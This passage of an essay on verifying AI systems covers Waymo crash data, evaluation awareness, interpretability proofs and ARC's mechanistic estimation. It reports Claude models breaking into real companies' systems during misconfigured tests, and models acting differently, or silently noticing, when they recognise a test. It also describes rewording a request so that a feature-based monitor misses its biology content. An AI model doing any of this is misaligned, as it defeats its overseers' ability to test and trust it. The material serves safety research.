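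| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| With pedestrians | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| With cyclists | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | 48% |

The data are Waymo's own, but they come from crash reports that federal rules require, and the company publishes enough data for others to repeat the calculation. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, a separate study by the insurer-funded institute IIHS, covers about 50 million driverless miles and 64 crashes serious enough that a human driver would probably have had to report them to the police.

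The comparison has some weaknesses. People don't report all their crashes, so Waymo raises the human injury rate using a national estimate of unreported crashes, which may be wrong for particular cities. The comparison also doesn't adjust for time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. And it pools many versions of the software, so some of the miles come from versions no longer in use.

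Even with this many miles, Waymo hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison of fatal crashes, so it doesn't publish a separate one. By the rule of three, if human drivers had one fatal crash per 100 million miles, a company would need to drive 300 million miles without one to show that its cars did better.

### Closed freeways

The comparison covers only surface streets, because Waymo has driven relatively few miles on freeways. It opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025 and paused them in May 2026. By then its cars had driven past closure signs into freeway construction zones in 13 incidents, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*. The company recalled about 4,000 cars and worked on a fix. Freeway rides began to return on 29 July, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026).

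On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles restricted the company's permit on 11 November. The department cited "recurrent incursions" that earlier fixes had not stopped, and called the freeway service an imminent hazard to public safety. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets. It stressed that nobody was hurt on Route 101 and no cars collided.

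The figures for surface streets are consistent with this, because they exclude freeways and cover only crashes. A car that drives into a closed lane and hits nothing doesn't appear in them. An overall rate is also a poor measure of how cars perform in a rare situation. If a fleet makes a million trips and 100 of them involve a closed freeway, the cars could fail on all 100 and the overall failure rate would still be only 0.01%.

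The return of the fault also shows how much testing a fix needs. To show that the repaired cars enter fewer than 1% of closures, testers would need about 300 closures without a failure, varied enough to count as independent. Millions of miles on open freeways wouldn't help. But once testers know about such a fault, they can test for it directly by setting up cones and signs on a test track. A determined search could have found this failure long before ordinary driving produced enough examples, if someone had thought to look for it and varied the closures enough.

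### Tests that a language model can recognise

The assumption that trials resemble real use is harder to defend for language models. A car's software normally works the same way on a test track as on the road, but a language model may behave differently in a test because its input often contains signs that it is one, such as an invented company or an implausibly convenient chance to misbehave. Researchers call a model's ability to tell tests from real use *evaluation awareness*.

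Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of real conversations but never when the conversation looks like a test. After it passes 10,000 recognizable tests, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.03% on its failure rate, but the true rate is nearly 70 times higher. More tests of the same kind would lower the limit and make it even more misleading.

A mistaken belief about the test conditions can also cause harm directly. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models broke into real companies' systems during security tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected Claude to the open internet. In an actual simulation, the same actions might have earned a good score.

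Anthropic's search for these incidents initially missed one. The first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It overlooked a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access, and one of those contained the fourth. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. It is much better evidence than the first scan, but it still depends on the software flagging the right transcripts and on Claude recognising an incident when it reviews one.

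Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is a broader assessment of whether the company's models might cause catastrophic harm by acting against people's intentions. It combines tests with other evidence, such as experience with earlier models and monitoring of the company's own use. Its stated limitations include that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes, and that some misbehaviour may appear only in particular contexts that are hard to find.

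METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agree as a best guess that the risk was low as of July, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of alignment training or safeguards. They call the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and are not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

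Their review was fairly light and relied on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed passages, though it removed nothing. The conclusion may not last, because an argument from limited capability gets weaker as models become more capable. Capability tests can also mislead, since a model may be able to do better than it did on the test.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the field has no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. AI companies report their models' scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has only taught the models to do well on those tests.

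Testers can reduce the gap by basing tests on real conversations and by monitoring models in use. Monitoring avoids artificial test conditions, but it finds a failure only after it has happened. This is acceptable for a rude reply but much less so for an irreversible action.

### The testers' reply

When people who favour proof object to relying on tests, testers reply that proofs have assumptions too, and that a false assumption can make a valid proof irrelevant. The proof of the seL4 kernel assumes that the compiler and the hardware work correctly. The proofs about the collision-avoidance networks used rounded arithmetic and assumed that the aircraft's measurements were correct. A test of a real car includes the camera, the dirt on its lens, the processor and the brakes. If any of these causes a failure during the test, the tester can see the failure, even if nobody had thought to write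 an assumption about its cause.

Butler and Finelli's own argument partly supports this reply. They showed that experiments can't confirm ultra-high reliability, and this remains true when the evidence for it is a proof. Nobody can run the finished system for 10^9 hours to check that the specification was right and the hardware behaved as assumed. They conclude that a choice between formal verification and voting programs at this level of reliability has to rest on extrapolation or on reasoning that no experiment can test.

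The two kinds of evidence still aren't equal. A proof's assumptions are usually explicit, so engineers can examine them one at a time and test the doubtful ones. Relying on 300 trials, however, means assuming that they resemble all future use, including conditions nobody has thought of.

For most trained networks, however, no proof is available. Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that life-critical systems demand formal mathematical methods, but that these methods are tractable only if engineers design the system to suit them. The seL4 team did this when they moved device drivers out of the kernel. Ordinary training does nothing to make proofs about a network tractable.

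## The case for explaining the network before proving anything

The seL4 team could prove properties of their kernel partly because they knew why each piece of code was there. Some researchers think people can recover similar knowledge about a trained network from its weights, and should do so before attempting a proof. In their view, proofs about networks are long because they consist of case after case instead of being based on how the network works.

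A loop invariant is the kind of explanation they want. With one, proving that the program finds the largest number in a list took a few sentences.

*Mechanistic interpretability* is the search for explanations of how trained networks work. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) shows that these explanations make *compact proofs* possible, which are much shorter than proofs that run the network on every input.

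### A network that finds the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small networks, each from different random starting weights, to do nearly the same job as that program. Each network takes a list of four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and should output the largest. The networks are transformers, the kind behind language models, with only one attention layer and about 8,300 weights. An attention layer combines information from different items by taking a weighted average. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of lists.

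By studying the weights, they found that the networks work roughly like this:

```
weight on item i = exp(a(t_i)) / [exp(a(t_1)) + exp(a(t_2)) + exp(a(t_3)) + exp(a(t_4))]
scores           = weighted average of V(t_1), V(t_2), V(t_3), V(t_4), plus D(t_4)
```

The items are t_1 to t_4. V(t) is a list of 64 scores, one for each possible answer, and D(t_4) is a further contribution from the last item. The network's answer is the number with the highest total score.

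- The attention a(t) rises by about 1.24 whenever t goes up by 1, so each number gets about 3.4 times as much weight as the number just below it.
- V(t) gives t itself a score about 22 higher than the average score of the other numbers, so the network copies whatever it attends to.
- D is small enough to make almost no difference.

For the list 5, 9, 8, 2, this gives 9 about 77% of the weight and 8 about 22%. The score for 9 is then about 12 higher than the score for 8, so the network outputs 9.

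This explanation is about as short as the one for the program, but it is only approximately true. The attention also depends slightly on the last item and on each item's position. Copying is less reliable for numbers below about 7, though that matters only if all four numbers are that small, which happens in about 0.01% of lists. A person can understand the network without these details, but a proof has to account for them.

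### Shorter proofs, weaker guarantees

Each theorem in Gross and colleagues' paper gives a lower bound on a network's accuracy over all possible lists. This limits the average error, not the error on every individual list. But the bound is certain, whereas one estimated from a random sample has some chance of being wrong.

A proof has two parts. One is a general argument that a certain calculation never overstates a network's accuracy, whatever its weights. The other is the result of that calculation for a particular network. The calculation is by far the longer part, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation.

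The brute-force proof runs the network on all 64⁴ lists, about 16.8 million. It needs no explanation and gives the exact accuracy.

The next proof uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. In the list 3, 17, 50, 20, the 3 and the 17 can only pull the network's output away from the right answer, 50. Replacing the less harmful of the two with a copy of the other gives a list that is at least as hard for the network. So if the network is right on the lists made up of 50, 20 and copies of 3, and on those made up of 50, 20 and copies of 17, it must also be right on the original list. The proof therefore only needs to check lists with at most three different numbers, and the number of cases grows with 64³ instead of 64⁴. It also calculates the tables for a, V and D once and reuses them.

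This "cubic" proof takes about 4 million times fewer operations than brute force and guarantees an accuracy of 95.3%. The guarantee is lower than brute force would give, partly because the proof ignores the order of the items and so has to assume the least favourable one. Going from 4 items to 10 would multiply the number of operations by about 170 billion for brute force, but by only about 6 for the cubic proof.

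A language model has a vocabulary of tens of thousands of word pieces instead of 64 numbers, so even a cubic number of cases would be too many to check. Gross and colleagues therefore looked for proofs that need only about 64² cases. These proofs rely on the rest of the explanation. Attention depends mainly on a number's size, so a proof can treat all the numbers well below the largest as one group and assume that the most harmful of them is present.

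To save more work, these proofs also find the worst case for each part of the network separately. This causes the same trouble as interval arithmetic, because the separate worst cases may be impossible in combination. Suppose a proof needs the minimum of f + g, where f = y, g = −y + z/100, and both y and z lie between 0 and 1. The true minimum is 0, but the separate minimums are 0 and −1, which add up to −1. Knowing that g hardly depends on z suggests a remedy. The proof moves the average of g over z, which is −y + 0.005, into the first part. The first part is then always 0.005, the second is at least −0.005, and the total is exactly 0. Gross and colleagues call this the "mean+diff trick", and it doubles the guarantee:

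| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy guaranteed (average of 151 networks) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Brute force | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic without the mean+diff trick | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Sub-cubic with simplified attention and direct path (D) | 2 million | 61.0% |

Other proofs avoid a step whose computation grows with the square of the network's width, and they guarantee an accuracy of only 28% to 32%. That is far above the 1.6% expected from guessing, but it is a loose bound for a network whose actual accuracy is 99.9%.

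Random sampling would give a higher lower bound on accuracy with much less effort. By Hoeffding's inequality, testing one of these networks on 10,000 random lists would show, with 95% confidence, that its accuracy is above 98%. The practical case for compact proofs therefore depends on whether they can establish properties that sampling can't, such as the absence of very rare failures. The proofs so far don't do this, because a guarantee of 95.3% still allows failures on nearly one list in twenty.

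### Small errors that a proof can't ignore

The guarantees get weaker mainly because of what Gross and colleagues call "compounding structureless errors".

The network's attention comes from multiplying four tables of weights. This gives a 64-by-64 table of how strongly each possible last item attends to each number. The table's main pattern, "attend more to larger numbers", is about 600 times as strong as the next one, so a proof can replace the table with this pattern and allow for a small error.

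A proof could save more work by simplifying each of the four original tables instead of multiplying them out. Each simplification again leaves a small error. But nobody can explain how these errors combine, so the proof has to assume that they combine in the worst possible way. The resulting limit on the error is orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which makes the guarantee worthless.

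Depth makes this worse. As with the 784 pixel changes in the gradient search example, 784 errors with the same sign add up to 28 times as much as errors with random signs typically do. If each of five layers multiplies the limit by an extra factor of 28, the final limit is about 17 million times too large.

Better explanations may not solve this. Gross and colleagues speculate that there is often no short, human-readable reason why such errors don't build up, and that the errors happen to be unrelated, as random numbers are. They suggest that researchers might give up worst-case guarantees and reason about the typical case instead, as people who estimate behaviour from the weights try to do.

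### Using proofs to grade explanations

A proof can show how good an explanation of a network is, even if the proof's guarantee has little practical value. An explanation can sound convincing and still be wrong. When a compact proof is based on an explanation, anything the explanation gets wrong or leaves out weakens the guarantee.

Gross and colleagues checked this by comparing networks and found that the more closely a network's attention table matched the single pattern in the explanation, the better the guarantee from a proof of the same length. They also counted how many numbers would still be needed to describe the network fully, assuming the proof's account of its structure was right. For brute force the count is about a billion, since each of the 16.8 million lists has 64 scores. The cubic proof reduces the count to about 16,000, and the shorter proofs reduce it to between 4,000 and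 8,000.

A grade of this kind would be useful when explanations conflict. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes a dispute about networks trained on group operations, which are rules for combining two things into a third of the same kind, such as performing one shuffle of a pack of cards after another. Two research teams published explanations of how the same network does this, and in 2024 Wu and colleagues pointed out that both seemed valid but contradicted each other. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compared four approaches to interpretability using criteria from the philosophy of science, such as simplicity and the ability to predict new observations. They consider compact proofs promising because they account for many of these criteria.

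The method has been hard to extend. Gross and colleagues studied networks with one layer and without the ordinary neurons that most transformers have. They never found a computationally efficient way to handle the copying step in their proofs, even though "it copies" seems to explain that step fully. Later work has applied guarantees to explanations of other networks. In 2026, for example, Hadad, Katz and Bassan developed a method with provable guarantees for finding the parts of an image network responsible for a behaviour.

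### Stand-in networks for language models

With language models, people may not even have a correct explanation to start from. Many of a model's neurons seem to respond to several unrelated things, so a list of active neurons is hard to interpret. Researchers therefore train a second network to imitate part of the model in a more readable form, and interpret that *stand-in network* instead.

A transformer keeps a list of numbers, H, for each piece of text, and each layer adds something to it. In GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, H has 768 numbers. Besides attention, each layer contains an ordinary network of neurons, called the MLP. There are two common kinds of stand-in:

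```
sparse autoencoder:   SAE(H) = W2·φ(W1·H + b1) + b2  ≈  H
transcoder:           TC(H)  = W2·φ(W1·H + b1) + b2  ≈  MLP(H)
```

The formulas are the same, but the weights differ because a sparse autoencoder is trained to reproduce H and a transcoder is trained to reproduce the MLP's output for H. W1 turns the 768 numbers into a much longer list, with 24,576 entries for GPT-2's stand-ins. The function φ, often ReLU, sets most of these entries to zero. Researchers call the entries *features*, and a feature is active if its value is above zero. W2 turns the features back into 768 numbers. A language model labels each feature, for example "mold growth", by summarising the texts that activate it.

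Researchers use *faithfulness* to mean how closely the stand-in matches the model. In 2024, *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* pointed out that replacing H at one layer with the output of one of the best sparse autoencoders of the time usually made the language model much worse at predicting the next word. It performed like a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation.

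That test used ordinary text. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, asked what happens when someone deliberately looks for inputs on which the interpretation changes. They took the 20 strongest features for a word in a sentence and searched for changes that kept the sentence's meaning but altered those features as much as possible. They measured the overlap by dividing the number of features in both top-20 lists by the number in either list, so an overlap of 1 means that the lists are identical. These are the results for each stand-in's worst layer:

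| Model | Stand-in | One word replaced with a synonym | Whole sentence rephrased |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | Sparse autoencoder | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| GPT-2 | Transcoder | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Sparse autoencoder | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Transcoder | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Sparse autoencoder | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Transcoder | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Sparse autoencoder | 0.54 | 0.33 |
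| Llama 3.2 1B | Transcoder | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | Sparse autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.12 |

An overlap of 0.27 means that 8 or 9 of the 20 features stayed the same, and 0.05 means that about 2 did. GPT-2's sparse autoencoder is the extreme case. Most of the others kept more than half of their top features after a single synonym substitution.

This could matter for safety. In one example, Gemma 2 was asked to describe how someone could culture a sample with laboratory equipment available online. At first, four of the eight strongest features for the word "culture" were about biology, which might lead an automatic monitor to flag the request. Ladner and Althoff found a small change that removed all four from the top eight.

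The example is less alarming than it sounds, because the search covered blends of the internal states that different paraphrases produce, and the state it found may not correspond to any sentence a person could type. The model may also respond differently to a paraphrase, in which case the features *should* change. GPT-2's next-word prediction changed for 21% of the single-synonym paraphrases.

### A guaranteed limit on the gap

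Because of this ambiguity, stable features aren't evidence of faithfulness. A stand-in that always showed the same harmless features would be perfectly stable and tell people nothing. Ladner and Althoff therefore also measured faithfulness directly, by looking for the smallest δ for which they could prove

```
|MLP(H) − TC(H)| ≤ δ     in every coordinate, for every H in a stated set
```

For a sparse autoencoder, H takes the place of MLP(H). The set is a region around the internal states that the paraphrases produce. The method finds δ by running the model's own layer and the stand-in side by side, subtracting one output from the other, and treating the whole arrangement as a single network. Bound propagation then gives guaranteed limits on the difference. A separate search looks for inputs that make the difference large, so the true worst case lies between the largest difference found and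 the guaranteed limit. A typical check of one layer takes about 1.4 minutes on a laptop.

For GPT-2, the gap is substantial at every layer. At layer 1, the sparse autoencoder's error is provably below 1 in each coordinate, but changing the input can move the model's own H by a similar amount. The gap grows in later layers, to the point where Ladner and Althoff doubt that the features can still be interpreted meaningfully. Loose proofs can't explain the growth, because the errors found by searching grow too.

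Training can reduce the gap. Ladner and Althoff retrained the sparse autoencoder for layer 6 of GPT-2 with a penalty on the whole range of errors that bound propagation allows. This cut the guaranteed error limit by about 90% and the average number of active features by 81%, to 13.9. Having fewer active features should make the interpretation easier to read.

They then counted how many of the top 20 features were certain to stay there. A feature is certain to stay if fewer than 20 others could ever exceed its lowest possible value. Even after retraining, only 2 or 3 of the 20 met this condition. That is a guaranteed minimum, so the real number could be higher. Since the retrained stand-in matches the model much more closely, Ladner and Althoff think the remaining instability comes mostly from GPT-2 itself.

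If that is right, improving stand-ins has limited value. A faithful account of a fragile model will change when someone rewords the input. The guarantees also cover only one layer at a time. To cover the whole model, each layer's possible outputs would have to fit inside the set checked for the next layer, and at layer 6 the checked set is about five times too small. Even a perfectly faithful stand-in could lack a feature for something dangerous, so not finding one in the list of features would not rule the danger out.

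### Checking attention heads in GPT-2

Attention is easier to interpret than the MLP because its weights show directly which words the model draws on, so researchers can study it without a stand-in. But they usually study one sentence at a time, and what they find might not hold for slightly different inputs.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues developed a way to prove that an observation about attention holds throughout a small neighbourhood of an input, in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026). Their method uses the fact that attention weights always add up to 1. Suppose bound propagation shows that three weights lie in the ranges 0.5 to 0.7, 0.3 to 0.5, and 0.2 to 0.4. The ranges alone don't prove that the first weight is the largest, because the first two could both be 0.5. But the three lower limits already add up to 1, so the weights must be exactly 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

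Zhang and colleagues tested a well-known finding about GPT-2. Each of its layers has 12 attention heads, which calculate separate sets of attention weights. Earlier researchers had identified two heads in the first layer, 0.1 and 0.10, that detect when a word has appeared before. Zhang and colleagues wrote 60 sentences in which a name appears twice and checked where each head attends most at the second appearance. On the unchanged sentences, head 0.10 behaved as expected in all 60 and head 0.1 in 36.

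They then allowed every number in the input to change by up to 0.0005. They could still prove that the main target of head 0.10 stayed the same in all 60 sentences, but they could prove this for head 0.1 in only one. At 0.001, head 0.10 still passed in 95% of sentences, and at 0.002 both heads failed. The two heads have the same published description but differ greatly in how reliably they fit it.

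These neighbourhoods allow changes of only 0.001 to 0.002, which is 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest different word, so the proofs don't cover replacing even one word with a synonym. They show that a finding doesn't depend on exact numerical values, which is much weaker than showing that it holds for similar sentences. For deeper layers, the method also estimates part of the error from samples and adds a safety margin. Zhang and colleagues searched for counterexamples to the results and found none, but a sampled estimate is weaker support than the full derivation available for the first layer.

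### Whether a full explanation is within reach

Two leading interpretability teams have moved away from trying to explain whole models. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more immediate safety problems. Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. That team had aimed to break models down into understandable components and describe how these work together, but a complete account has proved difficult. The team now favours work that can improve safety within about 18 months.

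Part of the reason to explain the network first is urgency. Lindsey says newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading what they write may reveal less. The team also investigates real incidents, where it matters what a model was representing internally when it acted.

One tool that fits these aims translates a model's internal state into ordinary sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe that state in words and another to reconstruct it from the description. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, this method revealed cases in which the model recognised that it was being tested but didn't say so. It is hard to get such direct evidence about evaluation awareness from ordinary tests.

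It is still far from a proof. The training rewards descriptions that help the second copy reconstruct H, and does not explicitly reward true ones. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings with independent methods. Anthropic uses monitors based on such tools, but Lindsey's team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

Other researchers think the field gave up on interpreting the model's own neurons too early. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that most neurons are understandable without a stand-in. The best-known counterexample was a neuron in an image network that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape common to both, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. He also describes a neuron in a language model that first detected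 the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself". Someone who saw only the final result might think the neuron detected unrelated things.

In a preliminary check of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of the cases examined have one main job, 7% have two related ones, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. He presents this as a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) provides some independent support. It found that individual neurons could steer a model's behaviour about as well as specially trained tools, and that they detected harmful text better than keyword searches, though usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

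According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that anyone understands less than 0.01% of how the best models work.

If Cammarata is right, people could stop worrying about the gap between a model and its stand-in, but they would still need to get from readable neurons to a proof. That step was hard for Gross and colleagues even though their networks were readable from the start. A label such as "detects do-it-yourself projects" only describes when a neuron responds strongly, but a worst-case proof also has to account for the combined effect of thousands of weak responses.

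## The case for estimating behaviour from the weights

Worst-case proofs about deep networks give weak guarantees largely because they have to assume that thousands of small, unrelated errors all push in the same direction. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, proposes to keep reasoning from the network's weights but drop that assumption, treating quantities as unrelated unless there is a known reason not to. The resulting estimate is usually much closer to the truth than a worst-case limit, but it comes with no guarantee.

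The Alignment Research Center (ARC) uses the term *mechanistic estimate* for an estimate of a network's average behaviour, such as its accuracy, that is deduced from the weights without averaging over sample runs. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) illustrates how this differs from sampling with an extreme case. A network takes n yes-or-no inputs, and a rough analysis of its weights suggests an average output of 0. When run on 100 inputs, the network outputs 1 every time. Sampling would put the average at about 1. The mechanistic estimate rises only to 100/2^n, because the runs establish the output for 100 of the 2^n possible inputs and give no reason to change the estimate of 0 for the rest. If the output is always 1, ARC expects the weights to contain a reason, and finding it would change the estimate.

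Estimating behaviour from the weights could be very useful for rare failures. Suppose a failure needs three conditions to hold at once, and each holds for one input in a million. If the network's structure shows that the conditions are independent, about three million runs are enough to measure them separately, and multiplying their rates gives a failure rate of 10^−18. Random sampling would need around 10^18 runs to produce one failure.

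The Alignment Research Center (ARC) also hopes to avoid the problem of models that recognise tests. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026) gives the example of asking whether a highly intelligent system would undermine human control in some unusual situation. Such a system might recognise a staged opportunity as a test, but estimating its behaviour from its weights wouldn't require staging one.

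Unlike most interpretability researchers, ARC doesn't need people to understand the explanation behind an estimate. The explanation could be as long and unreadable as the network's weights, provided an algorithm can use it to calculate the estimate.

### Two ways to grade an estimate

ARC mostly grades an estimate by its squared error for a given amount of computing. Random sampling is the baseline for comparison. Averaging N random runs gives an expected squared error equal to the output's variance divided by N, so 100 times as many runs make the typical error ten times smaller. A good mechanistic estimate has a smaller error than sampling for the same number of arithmetic operations. Because any single estimate can be accurate by luck, ARC averages the squared error over many networks.

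The other method, *surprise accounting*, measures how much coincidence an explanation leaves unexplained. One bit is the surprise of correctly calling one coin toss, so a one-in-1,024 coincidence is 10 bits of surprise (1,024 is 2^10). The total is the surprise of the facts the explanation relies on plus any surprise that remains about the network's actual accuracy once those facts are known.

Training selects unusual weights, so we should expect some surprising facts about a trained network. Picking the best of 1,024 random networks, for example, is 10 bits of selection. ARC considers a network fully understood when the explanation's total surprise is no more than the bits of selection that went into the weights.

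### The matching sampling principle

ARC conjectures that mechanistic estimates can always do at least as well as sampling. Its *matching sampling principle* holds that every type of network has an estimation algorithm, and every setting of the weights has a short explanation, which together satisfy these limits for any tolerance ε:

```
running time   ≤  constant × (1/ε²) × time to run the network once
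squared error  ≤  ε² × variance of the network's output
```

Sampling with 1/ε² runs achieves the right-hand sides, apart from the constant. An explanation is "short" if its length is at most proportional to the number of weights. The algorithm must also be mechanistic, a word that ARC hasn't formally defined.

The statement has a loophole, because the explanation could simply contain the answer. To close it, ARC splits the input into two parts, picks the first part at random, and asks for the average output over the second. A short explanation can't list the answers for every possible first part, because there are too many.

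The principle is based on the idea that a pattern too strong to be chance must have a cause. Suppose a rough calculation says that a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 half the time, but the true figure is 49%. Detecting the difference by sampling takes about 10,000 runs. One possible cause is that parts of the circuit share inputs and so tend to agree, and an explanation can include this. Another is that only the first 10 bits matter. They have just 1,024 combinations, and 49% heads would be unremarkable in 1,024 coin tosses. The explanation then only needs to list the 10 bits, and the algorithm can try every combination to get the exact answer.

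The same example shows why ARC promises only to match sampling. With time for 512 runs, the algorithm can check half the combinations and assume 50% for the rest, which is only slightly better than sampling. ARC expects a much bigger advantage on trained networks because they have more structure to exploit.

In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano, ARC's executive director, supports the principle with the history of mathematics and physics, where people have eventually explained essentially every surprising pattern in a computation. He thinks trained networks very likely have such explanations too. If so, it should be possible to predict how often one chess program will beat another without doing as much computation as playing the games would take.

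Christiano is less confident that anyone can find the explanations. In ARC's second version of the principle, an algorithm monitors the training and builds up the explanation in about as much time as the training takes. Christiano thinks there is a less than 50% chance that explaining a network is not much harder than training it.

### AlgZoo: networks with 10, 32 and 432 weights

The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* (January 2026) is a collection of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights. The best-studied ones report the position of the second-largest number in a list. They read the list one number at a time and keep a few neurons, h, as memory:

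```
h       =  max(0, A·h + B·x)      for each number x in turn
scores  =  C·h                    after the last number
```

A, B and C are tables of weights, and the position with the highest score is the network's answer.

The smallest of these networks has two neurons and 10 weights. Its input is a list of two numbers, so finding the second-largest means finding the smaller one. When both numbers are drawn from a standard normal distribution, the network is wrong on about one list in 13,000. ARC derived that error rate from the weights.

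Let D be the score for the second position minus the score for the first. D should be positive when x is larger and negative when y is larger. Because the network has only ReLUs and no added constants, D is linear within each of several regions, which meet at (0, 0) like slices of a pie. The signs and rough sizes of the weights show that there are six slices. In each one,

```
D = a·x − b·y      with a and b positive
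```

where a and b differ from slice to slice.

In four slices, we only need to know which of a and b is larger. In one of them, for instance, x is positive and y is well above x. There b is larger than a, so b·y must be larger than a·x, and D is negative, as it should be.

The line x = y, where the right answer changes, runs through the other two slices. In both, a and b are equal to within about one part in 2,048. The network therefore changes its answer along the line a·x = b·y, which is very slightly tilted, and is wrong only in the thin wedge between the two lines. A slope that is off by 1/2,048 turns a 45-degree line by half that amount, or 1/4,096 of a radian. Every direction from (0, 0) is equally likely for these inputs, so the error rate is the two wedges' share of a full circle:

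```
(2 × 1/4,096) / 2π  ≈  1/13,000
```

This is very close to the measured rate. It takes a handful of operations, while a sampler would need tens of thousands of runs.

The surprise adds up to about 40 bits:

| Fact used in the explanation | Bits |
| --- | --- |
| The signs of the 10 weights | 10 |
| Whether each of the four weights in A is larger than 1 in size | 4 |
| Which of a and b is larger in four slices | 4 |
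| a and b agree to one part in 2^11 in the other two slices | 22 |

The calculation is nearly exact, so almost no surprise remains about the accuracy. ARC thinks 40 bits plausibly matches the selection in training, which probably had to push a and b that close together. ARC therefore considers the network fully understood, though it has not measured the selection.

Checking slices one at a time doesn't work for longer lists, because the number of slices grows exponentially with the number of steps. The next network has 32 weights and finds the second-largest of three numbers with 98.5% accuracy. ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of cases, and the resulting estimates are roughly as efficient as sampling. ARC says it more or less understands the network, and it used what it learned to build a version by hand that is 99.99% accurate.

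The third network has 16 neurons and 432 weights. It handles lists of ten numbers and is 95.3% accurate. ARC worked out what five of its neurons do:

| Neuron | Approximate value after each new number |
| --- | --- |
| 2 | The largest number before the newest one |
| 4 | How far the newest number exceeds that, or 0 if it doesn't |
| 7 | How far the newest number falls short of the largest so far |
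| 6 | The same as neuron 7, but ignoring the number just before the newest |
| 1 | The same as neuron 7, but ignoring the number two before the newest |

(All five behave as if the list also contained a zero.)

Neurons 2 and 4 always add up to the largest number so far, which is the variable m from the program in the first section. The same kind of induction proves this if the weights are rounded to their ideal values. The neurons that leave out a number are useful because, when the largest number is left out, the largest remaining number is the second-largest. After 3, 7 and 5, neuron 7 is 2, because 5 is 2 less than 7. Neuron 6 leaves out the number 7, so it is 0. ARC built a network by hand that calculates all ten of these "leave-one-out" maximums. It is 99% accurate but needs 22 neurons.

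The trained network has only 16, so it must do something else. Most of the 11 undecoded neurons have dense connections to one another, and ARC couldn't match most of the trained neurons to those in its own design. The descriptions in the table are also approximate, and their errors matter more for the more complicated neurons. The partial explanation doesn't imply an accuracy of 95.3% rather than, say, 85%, so it isn't yet an estimate. ARC has challenged others to find an estimate that matches sampling, and would consider that a major breakthrough.

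Several people have tried to estimate the network's behaviour from its weights. Martin Keane reported on the forum LessWrong that the network becomes 100% accurate if every number except the two largest is set to zero, which suggests that its mistakes come from interference by the smaller numbers. But he found this by running the network, and a mechanistic estimate would have to deduce it from the weights.

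In the discussion of his post, Christiano wrote that explaining the AlgZoo networks would be "a huge milestone". A commenter then claimed to have calculated the accuracy from the weights as 0.953019, exactly the same as the sampled value. The code is private, and the commenter doesn't compare error with the amount of computation used. The exact match is also a reason for doubt, because a sampled accuracy is reliable to six decimal places only after more than 100 billion runs. The two figures may well come from the same sample.

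### Carrying a distribution through a random network

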